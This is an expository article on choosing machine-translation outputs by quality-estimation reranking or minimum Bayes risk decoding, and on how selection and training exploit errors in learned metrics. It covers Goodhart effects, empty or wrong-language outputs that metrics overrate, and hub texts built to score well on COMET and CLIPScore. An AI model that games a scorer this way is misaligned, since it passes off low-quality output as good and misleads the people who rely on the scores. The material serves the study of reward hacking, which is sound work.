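# Choosing a model's output by quality-estimation score or by minimum Bayes risk, and how each choice can be exploited

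## Background: sampling many outputs and scoring them with learned metrics

Quality-estimation (QE) reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding both sample many outputs from a text generator for the same input, score each one with an automatic quality metric, and return the one with the best score. QE reranking scores each output against the input, while MBR decoding scores it against the other samples. Researchers developed both methods mostly in machine translation, where years of human ratings make it possible to check whether the best-scoring outputs are also the best translations. They often are, but every automatic metric is sometimes wrong, and searching hundreds of outputs for the highest score will also turn up outputs that the metric has scored too high.

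### Why the most probable output is not reliably the best

A translation model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The usual way to choose a translation is to search for a highly probable one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations and extends them in parallel. Neither method uses any measure of quality other than the model's probabilities.

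Past a certain point, a more thorough search for the most probable translation gives worse translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search procedure that always finds the model's most probable translation and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of word overlap with a human translation. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, scored 30.3, although it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

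Part of the explanation is that a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A 20-token translation in which every token has probability 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.0008. The empty translation takes only one step, so it is more probable if the model gives a probability of just 0.001 to stopping immediately. The bias also favours short translations that aren't empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were only slightly longer than that.

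Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, give a more general reason. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and the model divides its probability among them. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. Even on sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability. When probability is spread this thinly, the choice of the single most probable output is close to arbitrary. As a group, though, the samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and more closely than the beam search outputs did. Eikema and Aziz concluded that much of the fault lay in the rule for picking an output and that a better rule would draw on the whole distribution, which is the basic case for sampling many translations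 and then selecting one.

Those experiments used models that are now old, but beam search with four to ten partial translations is still predominant in production systems, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites evidence that beam search also works well with large language models. But in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) found that the best of ten samples beat beam search on a large language model specialised for translation. The metric they used for this comparison was closely related to the one used to pick the samples, which may have biased the result in the samples' favour.

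Human ratings avoid that problem. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had four bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations out of 100. Single samples from a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 44.66. When a QE metric chose the best of 1,024 samples from the same model, the average rose to 67.42, close to the 69.42 average for single samples from a model ten times as large. The test covered only 50 text segments per model, and one random sample is a weaker baseline than beam search. Still, errors in the metric can't easily explain a gain of more than 20 points in human ratings.

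### Drawing the samples

A selection rule can only return an output that was sampled, so the sampling method matters. In MBR decoding, the sampling method also affects the scores, because the metric compares each candidate with the samples.

The simplest method is ancestral sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The samples therefore reflect those probabilities, including any errors in them. Most of the tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 make no sense at any given point in a sentence. Each of these has a tiny probability, but together they can be drawn often. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) gives an example from a German translation in which only five tokens had a probability of 2% or more at one position, and all the others had a combined probability of 21.4%.

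Epsilon sampling deals with this by discarding every token whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, such as 2%, and drawing from the rest. Two older methods, top-k and nucleus sampling, also cut off unlikely tokens, but less precisely. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however confident the model is. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that covers a fixed share of the probability, and in one case that Freitag and colleagues plot, reaching 90% took almost 400 tokens. All these methods can be combined with a temperature setting. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even before the draw, which makes the pool more varied but also riskier.

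### How people rate translations

Researchers use human ratings both to train learned metrics and to check them. Rating schemes differ in who does the rating and in whether a higher score means better or worse quality.

In direct assessment, a rater who is usually not a professional scores a translation from 0 to 100, and higher is better. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error with its type and severity, and the score is a weighted count of the errors. A major error usually adds 5 points and a minor one 1 point, but a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. Lower is therefore better, and zero means the translator found no errors. In a newer scheme called ESA, experts mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes ESA as a combination of the other two schemes,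 and Tan and colleagues used it for their Japanese ratings.

Published MQM scores need some care because they don't all use the same sign. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) reports that within a single 2022 dataset, English–German scores run from −25 to a perfect 0, while a perfect English–Russian translation gets 100.

MQM is slow and expensive, but cheaper crowdsourced ratings can mislead. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that crowd workers' ratings had a low correlation with professional translators' MQM scores, and warns that this casts doubt on conclusions from earlier crowdsourced evaluations. Human comparisons of two decoding methods are therefore more reliable when they use MQM.

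Freitag and colleagues used MQM to compare sampling methods for English–German translation, with 1,024 samples per sentence. Beam search scored 1.36, or somewhat more than one minor error per segment. MBR decoding scored 1.16 with ancestral samples and 1.04 with epsilon samples, while a human translation scored 0.55. So more than a third of the improvement over beam search came from switching from ancestral to epsilon sampling.

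### What a metric takes as input

The older automatic metrics require no training. BLEU counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation written by a person, and chrF does the same with character sequences. A correct translation that uses different words from the reference scores low on both.

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give. Its developers start from a pretrained language model and add a small layer that returns a single number. They then train the network on translations with known human ratings to minimize the squared difference between prediction and rating. Learned metrics agree with human judgement much better than metrics based on word overlap do. The errors they can detect depend on which texts they take as input.

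Some learned metrics receive only the output and a reference, not the source text. *BLEURT* (2020) introduced a metric of this kind, and MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, worked the same way up to its 2023 version. If the reference contains a mistranslation, nothing in the input to these metrics reveals it, and an output that repeats the mistake looks like a good match. This is a minor problem when the reference is a careful human translation, but a larger one in MBR decoding, where the reference is another machine translation.

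*COMET* (2020) added the source text as a third input. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) made the same change to MetricX, partly to help when the reference is poor.

Reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation (QE) metrics, take only the source and the output as input. They include COMET-QE and its successor CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues built on the COMET framework (*CometKiwi*, 2022). According to *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), CometKiwi turns the source and the output into two lists of numbers, combines these with their differences and products, and computes a score from the result. MetricX-QE is the reference-free form of MetricX. Since 2024, the same network can serve as both forms, run with or without a reference.

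| Metric | Input besides the output | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | reference | higher |
| BLEURT | reference | higher |
| MetricX-23 | reference | lower |
| COMET | reference and source | higher |
| MetricX-24 | reference and source | lower |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi | source | higher |
| MetricX-QE | source | lower |

The learned metrics are all trained mainly on ordinary machine translations, and their scores for unusual outputs can be badly wrong. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored empty translations from English into German. A human rater following the guidelines would give these zero, but their average score from a 2022 version of COMET was 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system. In a few cases across the languages they tested, an empty line scored higher than a real translation of the same sentence.

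Developers can fix a fault like this once they know about it, but faults that nobody has thought to test for remain a problem. Juraska and colleagues took translations and cut off a sentence or a large part of the ending. MetricX-23 ranked the full version above the cut one only 58% of the time, not much better than chance. MetricX-24, whose training data included artificial examples of such cuts, did so 99% of the time.

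### The selection rules and their exploitation

The selection rules choose among *candidates*, the N outputs sampled for a given input.

- QE reranking returns the candidate with the best reference-free score.
- MBR decoding returns the candidate with the best average reference-based score when sampled outputs, called *pseudo-references*, take the place of the human reference.
- A two-stage pipeline uses QE to keep the best M of the N candidates and then applies MBR decoding to those M.

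*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared all three within one framework, and the whole approach is now commonly called "quality-aware decoding" after it. QE reranking and MBR decoding remain the standard choices. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) call both "widely used" and study them in a typical set-up, with 1,024 candidates from epsilon sampling, COMET as the metric for MBR decoding, and CometKiwi for reranking.

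*Exploitation* is the selection of outputs that gain score through the metric's errors rather than their quality. It requires no intent by the generator. A candidate's score reflects its quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both good candidates and those with large positive errors. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to hit a weak spot in the metric.

When Tan and colleagues raised the number of candidates for Icelandic, a language their models handled poorly, the scores from learned metrics kept rising, but BLEU and chrF dropped sharply for all but the largest model. Many of the translations that the QE metric selected were mixed with text in unrelated languages such as Chinese. The learned reference-based metrics that the researchers used as a check also failed to detect the problem.

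MBR decoding can also lead to what Freitag and colleagues call "reward over-fitting". When they raised the temperature of epsilon sampling from 1 to 2 for English–German, the selected translations' score on BLEURT, the metric used to select them, rose from 78.6 to 79.6. But professional translators found more errors than before, and the MQM score worsened from 1.04 to 1.26.

The higher temperature would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only BLEURT. This distortion is called *metric interference*, and it makes an evaluation unreliable when the metric used to judge the outputs, or a related one, was also used to select them. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledge it in their own MBR experiments, which use COMET for both selection and evaluation, and caution that the gains they measure may not fully carry over to other metrics.

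## Reranking by a reference-free score

For a source sentence x and N candidates y₁, …, y_N, QE reranking returns

ŷ = argmax QE(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

where "argmax" means the candidate that gives the largest value. If lower scores are better on the chosen metric, the rule takes the smallest value instead. Each candidate needs one call to the scorer, so a pool of 1,000 takes 1,000 calls. MBR decoding compares every candidate with every other, which takes about a million calls for the same pool.

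This rule scores each candidate independently of the others. That keeps computation low, but it also means that overrating a single candidate can be enough to change the output.

### Why the highest score selects for error

A simple model shows how much of a winning score is error. Write each candidate's score as

score = quality + error

and suppose that quality and error vary independently from candidate to candidate, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The metric is then unbiased, because its errors average out to zero over all candidates.

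Reranking by a quality-estimation score favors candidates that the score overrates, so the errors of the selected candidates don't average out to zero. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's quality and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. A candidate with a score of 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The best of 100 scores therefore averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55, of which half, on average, is error.

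| Candidates | Best quality in the pool | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Reranking is still worthwhile here, since the winner's quality rises with the size of the pool. But its error rises just as fast, so the winner's score is on average twice its quality. A more accurate metric helps a lot. If the errors have half the standard deviation of quality, the winner of 100 candidates has an expected quality of 2.24 and an expected error of 0.56. If they have twice the standard deviation, the figures are 1.12 and 4.49.

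This effect is commonly called the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists it, under the name "regressional Goodhart", among four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual Bayesian remedy is to move each score towards the average, with noisier scores moved further. In the example above, this would halve every score. The winner's score would then be realistic, but the winner would stay the same because halving every score doesn't change their order.

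The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate with a score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected quality of 0.8, while one with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.4. Learned metrics are probably noisier on unusual outputs, but a QE metric that returns a single number doesn't show which scores are less reliable.

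### When more candidates make the output worse

In the example, a larger pool never hurts. This depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated the same kind of selection with other distributions and pools of up to 65,536 candidates. In most of the simulations they gave quality twice the standard deviation of error, so most of the variation in the scores came from quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising as the pool grew. They also tried heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are still rare but much more common than for normal errors. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy tails, the winner's quality rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With the heaviest-tailed distribution, selection never raised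 quality much above the average.

If errors are normally distributed, a candidate with a very high score most likely has both fairly high quality and a fairly high error. If errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely has ordinary quality and an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates above it eventually falls back to that of a random draw. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, a measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

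It isn't clear how much of this carries over to translation metrics. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, scorers trained to predict human preferences between chatbot answers. One of them gave 16,000 generated texts scores that were approximately normally distributed, which suggests that its errors aren't heavy-tailed. Some translation metrics also use a bounded scale, which limits how large their errors can be. But the proofs about score thresholds assume that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice.

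A bounded metric can do just as much damage if it reliably overrates some type of bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the generator has three possible outputs: a good one (quality 0.9) produced 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) produced 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) produced 2% of the time. The scorer correctly ranks the good output above the mediocre one but ranks the bad one above both.

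The paper uses this example to discuss reinforcement learning, but it can also be worked out for reranking. Reranking picks the bad output whenever it is in the pool, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N for N candidates. A single random sample has an expected quality of 0.74. With four candidates this rises to 0.84, because the pool very probably contains a good output and probably doesn't contain a bad one. With 19 or more candidates, reranking is worse than a single random sample. The expected quality falls to 0.47 with 100 candidates and to 0.40, the quality of the bad output, with 1,000. Yet the score is positively correlated with quality on ordinary samples, so a routine test of the metric could easily miss the problem.

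The effect of an overrated output also depends on how common that output is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of selection exactly for pools of up to 4,096 candidates. When the scorer overrated outputs that were bad and rare, true quality rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as the pool grew, then fell towards 0.10. When the scorer's largest error was on an already common output, quality fell from the start. So keeping the pool small protects against an overrated output only if that output is rare.

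A similar curve appears in real translations. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) reranked translations of whole documents and paragraphs between English and Japanese, choosing from up to 32 candidates for each. One of their scorers, EAPrompt, asks a large language model to list the errors in a translation and turns the list into a score. They judged the results with COMET-22, a reference-based metric. For one of their translation models, the COMET-22 score rose from 72.62 without reranking to 72.88 with two candidates, then fell to 71.30 with 32. When CometKiwi chose from the same candidates, the COMET-22 score rose to 77.71.

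CometKiwi and COMET-22 are related, so metric interference may account for part of that last gain, but it can't explain why the EAPrompt selections ended up below the starting point. However, a separate language-model judge scored the EAPrompt selections slightly higher with every increase in the pool.

The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates typically comes from the top 0.1% of the score distribution, so a metric's average accuracy may be a poor guide to that candidate's quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using an audit set to estimate how true quality varies with score rank, then deciding from that estimate how many candidates to allow. For translation, this would mean paying for reliable ratings of the highest-scoring outputs in particular.

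### A human comparison with MBR decoding

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues asked in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) whether a QE metric alone could replace MBR decoding, since it would need far fewer metric calls. They translated a 2021 news test set from English into German, drawing 1,000 samples per sentence by ancestral sampling, which doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. They used BLEURT for MBR decoding and reranked with COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, which they describe as the best QE metrics in the two most recent rounds of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign. Three professional translators, who could see the rest of each document, rated the results from 0 to 6.

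| Translation | COMET-QE-20 | COMET-QE-21 | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | 31.5 | not rated |
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-20 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 3.44 |

The reranked translations scored higher on both QE metrics than every other translation, including the human one. But the professional translators rated them lower than beam search output, by 0.42 points for COMET-QE-20 and by more than a full point for COMET-QE-21. Some of the chosen translations contained serious errors, and some were unrelated to the source sentence.

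Checking one QE metric against the other wouldn't have revealed the problem, because translations chosen with either COMET-QE-20 or COMET-QE-21 beat beam search on the other metric. BLEU scored the reranked translations lowest, but it also scored MBR decoding well below beam search, although the human raters preferred MBR decoding.

Freitag and colleagues suggest that the candidate pool may be the cause. Some samples were poor, and some were partly or entirely unrelated to the source. MBR decoding compares the samples with one another and penalizes those that differ from the rest. Reranking relies only on the QE metric and, in their words, "does not have this safety mechanism".

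This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Ancestral sampling puts more bad text in the pool than current methods do, which makes it an unusually hard test for a scorer. The QE metrics date from 2020 and 2021, and later ones are better. The two rules also used different metrics, and BLEURT had an advantage because its training data included random sentence pairs. These were added to improve its scores for very bad translations, which Freitag and colleagues say are frequent in MBR pools. They mention no such preparation for the QE metrics. The choice of metric clearly mattered, because the human ratings of the two reranked systems differed by 0.61 points, which is more than the difference between the better one and beam search.

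The safety mechanism also needs a reasonably good pool of candidates. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a translation model of 93 million parameters, about a quarter the size of the main one. MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 for beam search to 3.55, close to the worst reranking result with the larger model.

### Later human ratings

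Two 2023 studies were more favourable to reranking. Both translated from English into German, used epsilon sampling and the newer MetricX-QE, and had professional translators rate the results with MQM, where a lower score is better.

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, drew 256 candidates per sentence. Reranking them improved the human-rated score by about 9%, from 1.422 with beam search to 1.289 (lower is better), but MBR decoding wasn't rated by humans. Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, drew 1,024 candidates, and reranking improved the score from 1.81 with standard decoding to 1.50, a statistically significant difference. MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 1.41 with only 50 candidates. Both rules clearly beat standard decoding in this second study, but it reports no significance test between them and doesn't settle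 which is better.

These studies changed both the sampling method and the scorer, so we can't tell directly from them which change made reranking improve translations instead of worsening them. But another experiment by Tomani and colleagues suggests that better sampling isn't enough. They trained a translation model to add a quality label to each of its own translations, so it could serve as its own QE metric. It was a fairly weak metric, with a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of individual segments, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE.

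They then drew 1,024 epsilon samples from this model and returned the one with the best label. The results scored significantly higher on COMET than standard decoding, at 86.5 against 85.8, but the professional translators found more errors, and the MQM score worsened from 1.81 to 2.07. The model translated as well as the ordinary one when its labels were ignored, so the likely cause is the weak scorer. The labels still helped when Tomani and colleagues used them only to pick a shortlist of 50 and made the final choice by MBR decoding, which gave an MQM score of 1.45.

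In Tan and colleagues' human study, reranking with CometKiwi improved on a single sample for all five sizes of large language model tested. The gain was 16.5 points out of 100 for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, and 5.2 points for the largest, with 72 billion. The reranked translations from the largest model averaged 74.58, slightly above the human reference translations at 73.49, but that difference means little with only 50 segments. The study didn't include MBR decoding.

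The human evidence from Finkelstein and colleagues is less direct. They took a model already finetuned on human translations and trained it further on its own reranked outputs. Its MQM score with ordinary beam search improved from 1.183 to 1.099. Training it further on its own beam search outputs instead lowered its COMET score, so the benefit seems to come from the reranking.

In a separate experiment that started from the base model, one round of this training raised the COMET score from 57.79 to 59.63, but a second round with the same scorer lowered it to 58.06. Finkelstein and colleagues also reranked the outputs of a model that had already learned from a stronger model's reranked translations, which lowered its COMET score from 62.52 with greedy decoding to 60.56. They suggest that using the same method for both training and decoding overfits to the metric.

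### The case for reranking

The clearest advantage of reranking is that it takes less compute than MBR decoding. Finkelstein and colleagues needed about 4.2 seconds of processor time to score the 256 candidates for a sentence with MetricX-QE, and about 7.65 minutes, on newer and faster hardware, to score them for MBR decoding with BLEURT. That makes reranking 109 times faster at the scoring step. Both methods also require generating the candidates, which often takes more compute than QE scoring when the generator is a large language model.

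Independent scores also make it easy to add candidates a few at a time without changing the earlier scores, which could save a lot of computation. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found, for one translation model, that about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while others kept improving as the pool grew towards 1,024. Predicting which sentences will benefit from a larger pool is hard, especially for reranking. A recent levelling-off in the best QE score was one of the better signs that the next batch would add little, but it did not reliably predict the benefit of a much larger pool.

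The other main argument is that a QE metric, which takes the source sentence as input, can in principle detect a mistranslation that most of the samples share. In MBR decoding, those samples would tend to raise one another's scores. A metric that works without a reference isn't necessarily less accurate. On English–German translations with human ratings, Finkelstein and colleagues found that MetricX-QE ranked pairs of translations correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for BLEURT, even though BLEURT had human references in that test, which it doesn't have in MBR decoding.

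The usefulness of pseudo-references depends on the model that generates them. When Finkelstein and colleagues trained their small model on its own selected outputs, reranked translations gave better results than MBR translations (59.63 against 58.02 on COMET). When the candidates came from PaLM-2, a much stronger language model, MBR translations did better (63.62 against 62.35). They hypothesize that the small model's samples were too far from real references to be useful for comparison, while PaLM-2's were close enough.

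This suggests that reranking may be more useful with weak generators than with strong ones. With PaLM-2 itself, reranking lowered the COMET score from 63.23 with greedy decoding to 60.86 for German, and from 70.25 to 67.52 for Japanese. MBR decoding raised it in both languages. COMET scores may be biased towards MBR decoding here, because COMET was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT. The reranked outputs scored better than greedy decoding on MetricX, which is closely related to the QE metric used to choose them. Finkelstein and colleagues had no human ratings of the PaLM-2 outputs that could show which metric was right.

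## Errors that reference-free scorers reward

Reranking returns a bad translation whenever the scorer rates it above the good ones in the pool. Scorers regularly overrate several kinds of bad output. Some occur in ordinary samples, while others appear only when someone searches for them or trains a generator on the scores.

### A metric's own best output

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free metric is equivalent to a text generator. A translation model scores each pair of source and output, and a procedure such as beam search looks for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores each such pair, so anyone can search for its highest-scoring output at test time using only the source. The exact score of a reference-based metric also depends on a human reference, which a translation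 system doesn't have.

They ran such searches on three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model, so beam search with that model finds a near-best output. For COMET-QE, they reranked the beam search outputs of a strong 2019 system. The reranked German–English translations scored 0.478, 38% above the best system submitted to that year's WMT. For QuestEval, which scores summaries, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most. The resulting outputs always scored highest on the metric used to search for them, but reference-based metrics often rated them average or worse.

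One example uses the German word "Kater", which means both "tomcat" and "hangover". The source sentence is about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The human translation scored −1.6 on Prism-src, while a translation in which he has "one powerful cat" scored better, at −0.4. The model behind Prism-src had generated that translation, so it assigned the mistake a high probability.

COMET-QE learns from human ratings instead, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect that this makes it less biased towards machine output. But a system's COMET-QE score still depended largely on how closely its translations resembled the ones COMET-QE had picked in reranking (an average correlation of 0.92). A system that improves on those picks could therefore lose points for being different. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that reference-free metrics are useful for diagnosing a system's behaviour but shouldn't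 be used to measure progress.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue nearly the opposite. A translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of the source, and a reference is only one person's version of that meaning. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference specifies one of them, a metric that relies on the reference may penalize a translation that keeps the ambiguity. They also found that replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered COMET scores more than ten times as much as replacing the source. This is a good reason to want metrics that rely more on the source, but the experiment doesn't test how well QE metrics use the source.

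Deutsch and colleagues write about evaluation, but reranking is one of the searches they describe. Metric interference is therefore unavoidable when the same QE metric both selects and judges the outputs, but this doesn't mean that reranking makes translations worse. Reranking helps when the selected candidates are better than what the generator would otherwise return, and the improved MQM scores with MetricX-QE show that this can happen. Deutsch and colleagues also had no human ratings of their selected outputs.

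### Faults in ordinary samples

A scorer can reward fluent text that has little to do with the source. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, cite earlier research that found QE models trained on standard datasets rely heavily on how fluent the output is, at the expense of how well it matches the source. That would help explain the unrelated translations that human raters saw in the 2021 reranking experiment.

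Juraska and colleagues tested for this fault and several others as they had for the cut translations described earlier. The table shows how often MetricX-24 ranked the good translation above the damaged one when they trained it only on human ratings, and when they added artificial examples of most of the faults to the training data.

| Fault in the worse translation | Human ratings only | With artificial examples |
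|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 81.0% | 99.1% |
| Missing sentence or ending | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Whole translation repeated | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Missing final punctuation | 83.7% | 85.0% |

In these tests the metric also had a reference, but Juraska and colleagues report similar trends for the QE versions. A metric trained only on human ratings evidently doesn't learn to recognize even an empty output, probably because real systems rarely produce one.

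CometKiwi now does well on many of the same errors. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) compared correct Greek translations of English sentences with versions that contained an error. CometKiwi scored the correct version higher in 99.33% of pairs with an omission and 98.67% of pairs with a hallucination (invented content), but in only 72% of pairs with a wrong date or time. General-purpose sentence-embedding models, which were not trained to judge translations, scored the correct version higher in at least 93% of those date and time pairs. A wrong date is more worrying for reranking than an empty output because it can easily occur in an otherwise good candidate.

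Even failing on only one hallucination pair in 75 could matter in a pool of 1,000 samples, which may contain many hallucinations.

Length can also distort the scores. Zhang and colleagues took professional translations into ten languages and lengthened each passage from one segment to five. All six QE metrics they tested scored the longer passages lower. Depending on the language, the drop on a 100-point scale was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 QE, 1.5 to 5.6 points for CometKiwi, and 5.4 to 13.5 points for a judge based on the language model Qwen3-8B.

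Zhang and colleagues assume the translations are error-free and attribute the whole drop to bias, which may overstate the bias. In the MQM comparison of sampling methods described earlier, even the human translation averaged 0.55 error points per segment. At that rate, four more segments would add 2.2 points of real error, or 8.8 on the 100-point scale. The effect also matters more when comparing translations of different texts, for instance to filter training data, than in reranking, where every candidate has the same source.

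Their second experiment is closer to reranking. They had a language model paraphrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs in which the two versions differed in length but two professional annotators both judged them equal in quality. An unbiased scorer would favour the shorter version half the time.

| Scorer | Shorter version favoured, from English | Shorter version favoured, into English |
|---|---|---|
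| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Most of these biases are small, but they vary a lot by language. CometKiwi favoured the shorter version in 75.7% of the Japanese–English pairs. Changing the scorer can also reverse the bias, as happened with the Gemini judge.

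Zhang and colleagues traced the drop in MetricX-24's scores for longer passages to its training data, which contains few long translations with perfect scores. Larger versions of the metric weren't reliably less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying its prediction by the length, reduced the drop for passages of more than three segments.

Reference-free scorers can also reward output in the wrong language, because the source and output alone don't show which language the user wanted. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Chinese–English translation, scored with a version of COMET-QE. A correct translation of a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and an English one that added an invented list of advice about responsible drinking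 scored 5.60.

Newer metrics have the same weakness. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows four bad outputs for an English sentence to be translated into Chinese. One was in Korean, one was an English paraphrase, one added content, and one gave the translation twice. MetricX-24 gave each of them between 2 and 3.1 error points out of 25, about the penalty for two or three minor errors.

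Faults like these can affect reranking without any adversary, as happened with the Icelandic translations mixed with Chinese. A program that identifies languages can remove many such candidates before scoring. But He and colleagues note that these programs are unreliable for languages with very little data, which translation models also tend to handle badly.

### Texts that score well for almost any input

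Many learned metrics turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and base the score on the embeddings. Some embeddings, called "hubs", are close to those of many unrelated inputs, so a text with such an embedding can score well almost regardless of the input. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found such a text for the reference-based version of COMET.

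In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026), they then found hub texts for CLIPScore, a reference-free metric that rates an image caption by the similarity between the embeddings of the caption and the image. They averaged the embeddings of many images to find a point close to all of them, then used a trained model to turn that point into text. Finally, they replaced the text's tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that raised the average score.

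The hub text for one standard model starts with "today color photo" and continues with word fragments and stray symbols. It averaged 0.842 on the test images, while human captions for those images averaged 0.759. The hub text outscored human captions for all ten models tested on images from the collection used in the search, and for five of the ten on images from a different collection.

The search for that text took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors. A normal captioning or translation model would almost never produce such a string by chance, so hub texts are dangerous mainly when an adversary can add candidates to the pool. Neither study tested CometKiwi or MetricX-QE, and it remains unclear whether equally effective hub texts exist for them.

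### Scorers as training rewards

Training a generator to maximize a score exploits the scorer's errors more than reranking does, because training makes the generator produce more of the outputs that the scorer overrates. Reranking leaves the generator unchanged, so those outputs stay as rare among its candidates as they were.

He and colleagues used a method that amounts to repeated reranking. In each round, the model produced eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences. They trained the model on the translation of each sentence scored highest by a QE metric, then started the next round with the updated model.

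Repeatedly training a model on its own highest-scoring outputs could spread a fault quickly. Suppose that each round selects the highest-scoring of eight samples for each source text, and that the model learns to reproduce the selected outputs exactly. If 0.1% of its translations are initially in the wrong language and the metric always scores those highest, the wrong-language share rises to 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Under these assumptions, four rounds are equivalent to reranking 8⁴ = 4,096 samples from the original model, and ten rounds to reranking more than a billion. Real training changes the model less in each round, but the fault can still spread in the same way.

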